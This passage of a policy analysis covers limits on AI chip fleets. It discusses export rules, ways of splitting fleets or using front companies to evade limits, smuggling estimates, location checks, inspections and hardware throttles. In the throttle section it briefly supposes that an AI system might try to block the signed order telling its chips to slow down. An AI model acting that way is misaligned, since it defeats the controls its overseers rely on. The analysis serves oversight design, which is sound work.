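The United States once planned to limit total performance for most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have given most countries an allowance of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Close allies would have been exempt from this limit, and companies that met security requirements could have applied for larger allowances.

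A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of the country's allowance. Thirty buyers at that level would have received 51,000 H100s in a year, more than the country's entire three-year allowance. This exemption for small orders spared universities and small companies a lot of paperwork, but anyone able to set up thirty companies could have used it to get around the country's limit.

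The rule was never tested in practice because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

### Limits on which chips may connect

A government could restrict which chips can work together instead of counting them. Aguirre's list of permitted connections is one version of this idea, which researchers at RAND called a "fixed set" in 2024. Each chip has fast connections only to the others in its group, and data going anywhere else must use a much slower link.

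Fixed sets would make it hard to train a large model. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different data and must combine their results after every step. If the 128-chip group in Scher and Thiergart's calculation could send only 1 gigabyte a second to the outside instead of the 131 it needs, each exchange would take 131 times as long, and the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. Some training methods exchange results less often, so a fixed set would slow a determined developer but might not stop it.

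Such a limit hardly affects inference, because the text the same group has to receive would use less than a ten-thousandth of the slow link's capacity. An owner with 10,000 H100s in fixed sets of 16 could run as many copies of a 16-chip model as without the limit. The copies could also work together, because agents that read each other's output exchange only text.

However, fixed sets would make a throttle more effective in one respect, because the owner could no longer speed up a conversation by spreading a model copy over many chips. In the earlier example of H100s throttled to a fifth of their memory speed, a hardware limit of eight chips per set would hold each conversation to 35 tokens a second instead of about 130.

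Small sets also limit the size of the model. A set of eight H100s can't hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per parameter, though it can at 8 bits.

### Sixteen chips per unmonitored site

Some proposals use a limit on chips to decide which sites need monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would allow at most 16 H100-equivalents in any unmonitored facility. Anyone with more would have to keep them where inspectors can monitor their use.

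Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,000, about 2% of the threshold in the November rule, but they can run one copy of a large model. At the rate LMSYS measured, they could generate about 45,000 tokens a second if other chips processed the prompts.

A limit of 16 H100 equivalents needs a definition of "equivalent". Measured by TPP, 106 H20s count as slightly less than 16 H100s, so the limit would allow them. That is enough to fill 13 eight-chip servers, each able to run the large DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Measured by memory bandwidth, the limit would allow only 13 H20s.

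The treaty's limit is so low that the owner of a large fleet would struggle to stay under it everywhere. OpenAI's inference fleet in 2025 was equivalent to 480,000 H100s. The table shows how many pieces a company with that many H100s would have to divide its fleet into under different limits.

| Limit | H100s in each piece | Pieces needed for 480,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft treaty, per unmonitored facility | 16 | 30,000 |
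| November 2026 rule, per data center | 757 | 635 |
| Fixed sets of 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 480 |
| US plan, per company | 75,000 | 7 |

Setting up 30,000 secret sites would be very hard, and some of them would surely be discovered. Running 635 small data centers is much easier. The chips in each would draw about half a megawatt, and a company could rent space for them from existing operators. Creating seven companies takes only some paperwork. With fixed sets, all 480 groups can be in one building.

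### Whose chips count

A limit on a party's chips needs a rule for which chips count as that party's, and the choice of rule can change the total severalfold. Suppose each party may have up to 20,000 chips. A company owns 12,000, its two subsidiaries own 9,000 each, and it rents another 25,000 from a cloud provider.

| What the rule counts | Chips | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips the company itself owns | 12,000 | Yes |
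| Its subsidiaries' chips as well | 30,000 | No |
| Rented chips as well | 55,000 | No |

US export rules treat subsidiaries according to their ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities Worldwide* (2026) explains guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 31 May. Under it, a company whose parent has its headquarters in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if it operates elsewhere. A limit on fleets could use the same test and add up the chips held by a parent and all its subsidiaries.

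The test works less well when nobody owns a majority. If three AI companies each held a third of a fourth company that ran chips for all of them, the fourth would have no obvious parent. The November rule has a broader test, under which chip sellers and data centers are supposed to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the countries it targets. A limit on fleets could assign the fourth company's chips to its owners according to the share each one uses.

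A chip's location doesn't reliably show who controls it. The Chinese government told companies to keep their H200s outside the mainland, so some went to Hong Kong. The Next Web notes that engineers on the mainland can use those chips over the network. A count of chips on the mainland would leave out the ones in Hong Kong.

### Rented chips

The Bureau concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until November, a Chinese company could therefore rent abroad the same chips that US rules barred it from buying. Alibaba did so through Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian company, according to Hawkins and King. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described renting through the cloud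 as one of the easiest ways for companies to get around limits on buying.

The November rule counts rented access above its threshold. It applies even if a data center starts serving Chinese companies only after the chips have arrived, and even if the current holder took no part in the original purchase. Data centers that already provided Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see in online shops and on social media. But the chips that run these systems could run a language model the next day, so a limit on what a fleet *could* do would have to include those chips.

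It isn't clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. Wiley refers to computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If a data center rents 700 H100s to each of 20 unrelated Chinese companies, no single customer exceeds 12 million TPP, but together they have 222 million. The operator needs no licence if the threshold is per customer, but if it is per data center, the operator needs one once it rents to a second customer.

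A limit on total inference should count each chip once, toward the allowance of whoever decides what runs on it, or of its owner if it is idle. If a rented chip counted for both its owner and its user, a cloud company would use up its own allowance by serving customers. If idle chips didn't count for their owner, the owner could keep any number of them and switch them on later. The regulator should look at the highest number of chips a party controls at any moment rather than the monthly average, since a company could rent 10,000 chips for one busy hour and then return them.

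Even then, a party can get inference without controlling any chips by paying another company to run a model and send back the output. A regulator concerned about one company having too many AI workers would want the limit to cover these purchases. The simplest way is probably to have the seller report its largest customers, and to count the chips serving each one against that customer's allowance.

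### Splitting a fleet

An owner can weaken a per-site or per-company limit by creating more sites or companies. The November rule addresses the problem with sites by applying its threshold to a single data center or to a group of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

This definition suits training, where sites have to exchange data constantly, but sites that run separate model copies don't need to exchange anything. A customer could rent 750 H100s from each of 100 unconnected data centers and have its own software send each request to whichever site was free. Every site would stay just under the threshold, but the customer would have 75,000 H100s. It is debatable whether these sites count as linked, since only the customer connects them.

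Some Chinese companies may already be moving in this direction. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises an article in which SemiAnalysis suggests that Chinese AI labs may respond to the rule by training models in China and running them abroad. The easiest way to do this without a licence would be to run the models in small pieces.

If each company may have 75,000 chips, an owner can also set up a second company with its own allowance. The ultimate-parent test catches this when the ownership is on record, but not when a friendly investor or an employee holds the shares. In an example CNAS gives from chip manufacturing, researchers found in 2024 that Huawei had probably used another company, Sophgo, as a front to obtain nearly three million chips that it couldn't legally order from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

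The remedy is to add up each party's chips across all sites, and to treat companies as one party if they act together, for instance by running the same unreleased model or sending their results to the same place. A site limit can still help inspectors, but it can't replace a party limit. Limiting what a whole country can run also requires a cap on the number of parties or on their combined total.

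### Who keeps the running total

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, has objected that companies can't comply with a country-wide limit because no company knows the running total. Nvidia knows what it has shipped to a country, but AMD's sales are confidential, and resellers may have moved chips in or out.

This objection is fair against a rule that makes each seller responsible for the national total, but much weaker if the government keeps the count. Sellers would apply for a licence before each large shipment, and the licensing office, which sees everyone's applications, would subtract each approved shipment from the remaining allowance. A seller would only need to know whether its own shipment had been approved. The office would still miss any chips that were smuggled in or sold in small orders that needed no licence.

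The January rule avoids the problem by having each company compare its own exports with its own US sales. That comparison is still difficult, because much of Nvidia's output goes to server makers before it reaches a final customer, so Nvidia has to find out how many chips stayed in the United States. CNAS had no direct figure for this and based its 85% on the known locations of AI supercomputers.

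The November rule relies on what sellers and data center operators know. An operator knows how much computing power it provides to a customer but not what that customer rents elsewhere, so ITIF's objection applies again if the limit covers the customer's whole fleet. The customer does know its total, so a regulator could require every large party to declare all the chips it owns and rents, and check the declarations against reports from sellers and cloud companies. Before renting chips to a customer, an operator could then ask for proof that the customer has enough of its allowance left.

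## Checking how many chips a party controls

When a party declares its fleet, the regulator has a number to check but doesn't know whether it includes every chip. Undeclared chips matter far more if they are unthrottled. Suppose a party declares 100,000 chips, all held to a tenth of their full rate, so that together they run as fast as 10,000 unthrottled ones. Another 5,000 undeclared chips would raise the party's true rate 50% above the declared one if they had no throttle, but only 5% if they had the same throttle.

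For chips of a single model, where the throttle holds each declared chip to a fraction f of its full rate:

extra rate = (undeclared throttled chips + undeclared unthrottled chips ÷ f) ÷ declared chips

A stricter throttle therefore requires a more accurate count. The table shows this for a declared fleet of 100,000.

| Declared chips run at | Rate added by 5,000 undeclared unthrottled chips | Undeclared unthrottled chips that add 10% |
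| --- | --- | --- |
| Half speed | 10% | 5,000 |
| A fifth | 25% | 2,000 |
| A tenth | 50% | 1,000 |
| A twentieth | 100% | 500 |

An unthrottled chip that its owner declares as throttled distorts the regulator's estimate of total capacity almost as much as a hidden chip does. If the declared cap is a tenth of the full rate, the regulator would count only 10% of the chip's actual maximum throughput.

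### Factory and packaging records

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory, because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Deliveries from the few companies that make high-bandwidth memory could provide a second check on the chip count.

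Factory records show how many chips exist and who ordered them, but the buyer may be a front, as Sophgo probably was for Huawei. Tracking that starts now would also miss the chips already shipped, none of which has a throttle.

The manufacturers keep these records for their own use, but no international body collects them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals. Six include production tracking, and only three would send inspectors into factories. Scher and Thiergart's survey of verification methods includes both.

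Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking, together with controls on transfers and factories, would be enough for new chips today. They say that if these measures failed, governments could halt production at a handful of sites, and that a factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret. That seems right for chips made at TSMC. It is less clear for chips made in China, because the paper doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

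### Sales and export records

After packaging, a chip usually passes through a server maker and perhaps a distributor before it reaches a data center, and each sale leaves a record. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search. A million unthrottled chips can do as much inference as 10 million of the same model capped at a tenth of their speed.

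Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the 20.2 million to specific buildings, though it looked only for large ones.

Export records show where a shipment was supposed to go. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China. At $30,000 per chip, that is around 450 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, roughly a thousand times as many. C4ADS says its total is almost certainly too low, because it used six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

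Sales records also don't show who rents a chip. To learn that, a regulator needs the billing records of cloud companies, which already list the type of chip and number of chip-hours each customer used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this method as deployable now. But someone would have to add up a customer's rentals from every cloud company, and billing records don't cover chips that a company owns and runs itself.

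### A registry of serial numbers

A registry would combine these records into one entry per chip, listing its serial number, model, throttle, owner, location and current user. Both parties to a transfer would report it. The regulator could then spot a chip that two parties had declared, or one that a seller had shipped but nobody had declared. Seven of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include a registry of chip locations, but nobody has built one for the whole industry.

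A registry can't show chips that were never entered in it, and owners may report working chips as broken. If 9% of AI chips fail each year, which is one estimate from the section on older chips, an owner of 100,000 chips would report about 9,000 failures a year. The owner could hide several thousand working chips among them unless the regulator collected the broken ones.

Someone could also swap the label on a chip, so inspectors need to identify the chip itself. Recent Nvidia chips hold a cryptographic key for signing messages, but Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract it. They propose identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but a registry would need the method to work for millions of chips.

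### Location checks

A chip's reply to a message can show roughly where it is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal, the chip sends back a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If the reply takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. In optical fibre, where signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, the limit is closer to 100. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The chip researcher Erich Grunewald describes the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which adds that it has already worked in a demonstration on H100s. Fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location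 Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

Estimates of the accuracy differ:

- CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a research center at Georgetown University, puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports mandatory checks, gives about 50 miles.
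- Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, also in favour, gives a median of about 60 miles and considers this enough to identify the right country almost every time.

The method may not show which side of a border a chip is on when the two sides are close. Singapore, for example, is less than 20 miles from the data centers across the strait in Malaysia. The method also can't reliably tell neighboring data centers apart, so it is little help with a limit on each site.

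A limit on each party depends more on who controls a chip than on where it is, and a location check doesn't show who is using the chip. The check still helps keep a count up to date, because if 5,000 registered chips stop replying, the regulator knows which ones to look for. Unregistered chips never receive a signal, so the check can't count them.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'* relayed an earlier Reuters report describing an Nvidia tool that uses communication delays to estimate roughly where a chip is.

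Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia had sold about 9.4 million AI chips by late October 2025, so the tool covers roughly 1% of them or less. Voltgrid News points out that the company gave no start date for the new requirement and no list of covered models. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips and so leave out the A100 and H100. Covering Blackwell chips such as the B200 still matters, because they have no throttle and will be among the fastest old chips if a throttle becomes mandatory.

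### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. A version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August would have required covered chips to have a location verification mechanism within a year of the law's passage.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It lets the Commerce Department choose among about four kinds of mechanism, and location signals are only one of them (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Periodic audits would also satisfy it.

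The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March that the tracking requirements might be infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

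As of early December 2026, Congress hasn't passed the bill, but negotiators are considering including it and two other chip security bills in the annual defense bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled for the first time that he supports stronger restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

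Even if it passes, the Act will provide only part of what a limit on fleets needs. It covers only chips that go abroad, and most of the computing power sold since 2022 stayed in the United States. It also can't serve as the basis for a throttle, because a clause quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's capability, such as a kill switch.

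### Site inspections

Inspectors can see the chips, read their serial numbers and test whether the throttles work. They don't need to check every one. If a share m of the chips on a list is missing and inspectors ask to see k of them, chosen at random, then:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − m)^k

If 5% of the chips on a party's list are missing, checking 60 of them at random gives a 95% chance of noticing. If 1% are missing, the same chance requires checking about 300. These numbers are nearly the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000, so sampling takes little work even at a large site. But sampling from the list only reveals listed chips that are absent. To find unlisted chips, inspectors have to search the whole site, including the storerooms.

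Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which gives owners time to move things before inspectors arrive. An owner could also show the same chips at two sites on different days, unless inspectors compare the serial numbers.

Nvidia already visits customers' sites after delivery, but the results can be unclear. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, which rented chips to Alibaba. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025, Nvidia found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia told US officials that its staff had visited eight data center operators, but two of the operators denied having any of Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all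 of the chips, but it did not say how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

More than a third of the chips were unaccounted for, so a random sample of ten would almost certainly have included a missing one, if Nvidia had a list of serial numbers to draw from. It was harder to find out whether the missing chips were in a warehouse or in another country, and outsiders still can't check Nvidia's answer. To check it, a regulator would need its own inspectors, or at least the serial numbers that Nvidia's staff recorded at each site.

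### Power use and satellite images

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. To find hidden ones, a government can look for their cooling equipment in satellite images or their electricity use in utility records. Both methods exist today but work poorly on small sites. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each site size. The last column shows how much a hidden site of unthrottled chips would add to the declared fleet of 100,000 H100s running at a tenth of full rate.

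| H100s in the hidden site | Power | What is visible from outside | Rate added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this size | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 1% |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single test, in which a program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every one above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test didn't involve owners who were trying to hide their data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

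Power records have the same weakness. A data center draws a steady load day and night, but so do factories and cryptocurrency mines, and the United States has at least 137 such mines. A load of 100 kilowatts is typical of a mid-size business, and there are millions of those. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that no published study has measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training.

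A throttle would make power use harder to interpret. In the earlier example of a throttled chip that draws 40% of its normal power, a 10-megawatt site could hold either 10,000 unthrottled H100s or 25,000 throttled ones. If the throttle held chips to a tenth of their normal speed, the 25,000 throttled chips would do a quarter as much inference as the 10,000 unthrottled ones.

For inference, ten hidden sites of 1,000 chips are about as useful as one site of 10,000 and much harder to see from above. But each extra site needs staff, a lease and a power contract, and any of these can reveal it. For sites this small, informants and business records are probably more useful than satellites.

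Power is more useful for checking an order before the chips leave the seller. Grunewald describes a company in Thailand that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centers have only a few hundred megawatts in total. A seller who had asked to see the buyer's power contract might have noticed the problem.

### How many chips have escaped the count

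US export controls provide the best available evidence of how many chips a limit might miss when buyers are determined to evade it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total computing power.

The estimate combines two methods:

1. One starts from chips that left legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI lists cases from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts allegations that may be false or overstated, then scales up for cases that nobody has discovered. The result is about 530,000.
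2. The other starts from the black market in China. It multiplies the number of sellers by the volume each is likely to handle and adds an allowance for sales that bypass them. This gives about 700,000.

The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI assumes 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Megaspeed dispute also matters, because those 50,000 chips account for 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in known cases. If Nvidia did find nearly all of them, the total falls to about 171,000.

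Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated a median of around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent, faster models.

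SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) write that the company's database of chip production and destinations shows more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. This excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. SemiAnalysis sells access to the database and gives no range for the figure.

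The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can run depends on how much power each chip uses. At the roughly 1.3 kilowatts per H200 implied by US officials' 75,000-chip plan, it would run about 1.1 million H200s. At the 1.8 kilowatts per chip of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, it would run about 830,000 B200s, which have the arithmetic speed of 1.9 million H100s. Both results are well above Epoch AI's median, but SemiAnalysis published its figure in November 2026, so it may include chips that arrived this year.

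According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), China reports importing 75 times the value of servers from Taiwan that Taiwan reports sending there. Much of this gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so servers that pass through a third country appear only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. Prices are better evidence that AI servers are reaching China. Servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers.

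Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips, which would draw around 400 megawatts. So the public statistics support roughly a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on SemiAnalysis's private data and on earlier years.

These errors would be much more serious under a throttle. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. If a regulator missed the smuggled chips, the true total would be 55% above the count. If a throttle then slowed the counted chips to a tenth of their speed, they would have the inference capacity of 120,000 H100s. The smuggled chips would still have the capacity of 660,000, about 85% of China's total.

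### Which chips to check first

A regulator should rank chips by how much each would add to the total inference rate if it went uncounted. If new chips are throttled to a tenth of their speed, a hidden unthrottled B200 adds as much arithmetic speed as 23 throttled H100s, a hidden unthrottled H100 as much as ten, and a hidden A100 as much as three. The most urgent task is therefore to find unthrottled chips of recent generations, mainly H100s, H200s and Blackwells.

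Of those chips, a regulator should check the million or so with no known owner before the ones at large cloud companies, whose accounts and billing records would make a large omission hard to hide. Little-known companies are riskier buyers. In most of the alleged smuggling cases Grunewald describes, such a company had ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for. A regulator could start with sales records since 2022, pick out the buyers whose orders look too large for their business or their power supply, and ask each to produce a random sample of chips by serial number.

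New throttled chips need less attention per chip because the regulator can register them at the packaging plant and each missing one adds little to a party's total inference rate. But a chip whose throttle no longer works needs as much attention as an unthrottled one. Serial numbers don't reveal which throttles have failed, so inspectors should also run a speed test on some of the throttled chips they sample.

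## Setting the per-chip cap and the chip limit together

A regulator with a rough idea of how many chips the count misses can build that number into the limit. It is easiest to work in units of one full-speed chip of a chosen model, such as the H100:

1. Fix T, the total inference rate the party may reach.
2. Subtract O, the rate of the older unthrottled chips the party will keep.
3. Subtract U, an allowance for chips the party may control without declaring them.
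4. Divide the remainder by f, the rate of one new chip under the cap.

number of new chips allowed = (T − O − U) ÷ f

Suppose T is 10,000, the party keeps 4,000 old chips, and the regulator leaves a margin for 1,000 undeclared ones. The remaining 5,000 would cover 5,000 new unthrottled chips or 50,000 new chips capped at a tenth of full speed.

If the old and undeclared chips already use up the total, no cap on new chips is strict enough. The regulator then has to remove some old chips or accept a higher total.

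The cap also has to be a fixed rate rather than a percentage of each chip's own speed. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so 50,000 B200s held to a tenth of their own speed would match 11,400 H100s at full speed. That exceeds the permitted total even without counting any old chips.

### What the throttle adds once chips are limited

Both versions of the example allow the same total, so the case for a throttle has to rest on something else.

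One argument for throttling is that a throttled chip is worth less if it is stolen or smuggled. If 1,000 new chips disappear to a secret site and the party replaces them, the true total inference rate rises by 10% if the chips are unthrottled and by 1% if they run at a tenth of full speed. But the throttled fleet also has ten times as many new chips that could go missing. If 2% of the new chips disappear in either case, the party gains 100 full-speed chips from one fleet or 1,000 throttled chips from the other, and both add the same inference rate.

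The benefit of the throttle depends on what limits diversion. Smugglers have to buy, ship and house every server, so the throttle helps against smuggling. It makes little difference to diversion through false reports of broken chips, because those reports probably grow with the size of the fleet.

A hidden fleet of throttled chips also needs more space and power than an unthrottled fleet with the same inference rate. In the earlier cost example, an unthrottled chip draws 1.5 kilowatts and a throttled one draws 0.6. A secret site with 2,500 unthrottled chips would need 3.75 megawatts. Matching its inference rate with chips throttled to a tenth of full speed would take 25,000 chips and 15 megawatts, well above the 10 megawatts from which the satellite test described earlier detected every data center. This only helps against new chips, and anyone building a secret site would rather use old,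 unthrottled ones.

A throttle also slows each agent, because spreading a model copy over more chips recovers only part of the lost speed. With only a chip limit, 5,000 unthrottled chips can still run their agents as fast as the hardware allows.

Finally, a regulator can tighten an adjustable throttle later. In the example, changing the cap from a tenth to a twentieth would lower the total from 10,000 to 7,500 without anyone moving a chip. Getting the same reduction from unthrottled chips would require taking 2,500 of them out of service and having inspectors check that they stayed off.

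### How far the simulated throttle can go

The Princeton design is the most detailed available for an adjustable throttle. Ma and Forzani chose four controls that limit how quickly the chip's processing cores get data. Three act on the L2 cache by closing off part of it to new data, delaying each request to it, or limiting how often it can respond. The fourth makes sections of the small memory inside each core take turns. The table shows how much speed the simulated A100 lost at each control's strongest setting, which is either an eighth of the normal resource or eight times the normal delay.

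| Control | Loss when reading prompts | Loss when writing answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache reply rate | 66% | 19% |
| Memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

No single control slows both kinds of work much, so a per-chip cap would need at least two. No single control reaches the 90% cut in the example either. When the researchers paired controls that each roughly halved the chip's speed, most pairs left it with more than a quarter of full speed, because the second control partly restricted something that the first had already slowed. The strictest cap that the simulation supports is therefore about a fifth of full speed, and only for one kind of work at a time.

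The effect of each control also depends on batch size, the number of tokens the chip processes together. The cache delay works best on small batches. It loses most of its effect somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens, above which the other controls limit the rate. If a regulator used only the delay, an owner with enough memory could recover much of the total rate by serving more conversations at once. An acceptance test for a throttle should therefore cover both small and large batches.

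The other results are encouraging. Each control needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on a chip of this size. A control changes its setting in one clock cycle, and the chip's speed settles within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles when it is reading prompts. (The paper converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed of 1,410 megahertz it is 57 microseconds.) Rewriting the software would probably recover little of the lost speed, because the programs in the test already adapt to the hardware they run on.

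The throttle also slowed five of six programs for other tasks, such as graphics and scientific computing, far less than it slowed the language models. The sixth relies heavily on the memory inside each core. Switching off whole cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

Security is the weak point, because Ma and Forzani assume, without testing it, that an attacker may hold the chip but can't alter its circuits. They also leave open how the order to slow down reaches the chip. They suggest that a trusted authority could send a signed message, but admit that an AI system or its owner may try to block the message.

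A chip that slows down automatically unless it has a current permit is safer than one that slows down only when ordered, because the order may never arrive. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes a secure processor that checks an AI chip's work against a set of rules, and it includes expiring licences of this kind. Regulators could update the rules without new hardware, and each update could require signatures from several governments. That would make a single stolen key less dangerous, but it could also let one government block stricter rules.

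The memo also calls for the device to disable itself permanently if anyone opens it or cuts the power to its sensors, perhaps by igniting a small charge of nanothermite. The hope in the memo was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025, but the assessment cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still found none.

### Waste and latent capacity

A chip limit weighted by performance already holds the total at 10,000. Adding a throttle and allowing more chips to make up for it means the party buys 50,000 chips to do the work of 5,000. If a throttled chip costs $24,000 and draws 0.6 kilowatts, as in the earlier example, the new chips cost $1.2 billion instead of $200 million and need 30 megawatts instead of 7.5. The owner could use some of the idle hardware for scientific computing, but few companies that buy 50,000 AI chips have enough of that work to use it all.

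The more serious objection is that the extra chips are a reserve of computing power. Latent capacity is the rate a fleet would gain if its throttles failed or someone lifted them:

latent capacity = number of throttled chips × (1 − f)

Throttling 50,000 new chips to a tenth of their speed holds back the throughput of 45,000 full-speed chips. If every throttle failed, the new chips would run alongside the 5,000 old and undeclared ones at a total rate equivalent to 55,000 full-speed chips, or 5.5 times the permitted rate. With 5,000 unthrottled new chips instead, the total would stay at 10,000 because there would be no throttles to fail.

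| New chips run at | New chips allowed | Total if every throttle fails | Share of failures that adds 10% to the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 5,000 | 10,000 | – |
| Half | 10,000 | 15,000 | 20% |
| A fifth | 25,000 | 30,000 | 5% |
| A tenth | 50,000 | 55,000 | 2.2% |
| A twentieth | 100,000 | 105,000 | 1.1% |

The totals would be even higher if the undeclared chips were new ones. An allowance of 1,000 covers 10,000 undeclared chips running at a tenth. If their throttles failed too, the total would reach 64,000.

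Throttles are also likely to fail all at once. A chip limit usually fails a few chips at a time, because someone has to acquire each extra chip. But if every chip has the same throttle, one leaked key or design flaw could unthrottle all 50,000 in a day. A government that decides to leave a treaty could also quickly reach 5.5 times the limit by removing the throttles from 50,000 chips it already owns. If it had 5,000 unthrottled chips instead, it would have to find another 45,000, which might take months and would be hard to hide.

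The owner also has a strong motive to defeat the throttles, since at $40,000 per chip, doing so would be worth as much as $1.8 billion of new hardware. Owners who would never break the law might still lobby for a looser cap.

### Choosing the cap from the worst case

A regulator can control latent capacity by setting a second total, W, which is the highest rate it could tolerate if every throttle failed. The two totals then determine both limits:

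number of new chips = W − O − U

f = (T − O − U) ÷ (W − O − U)

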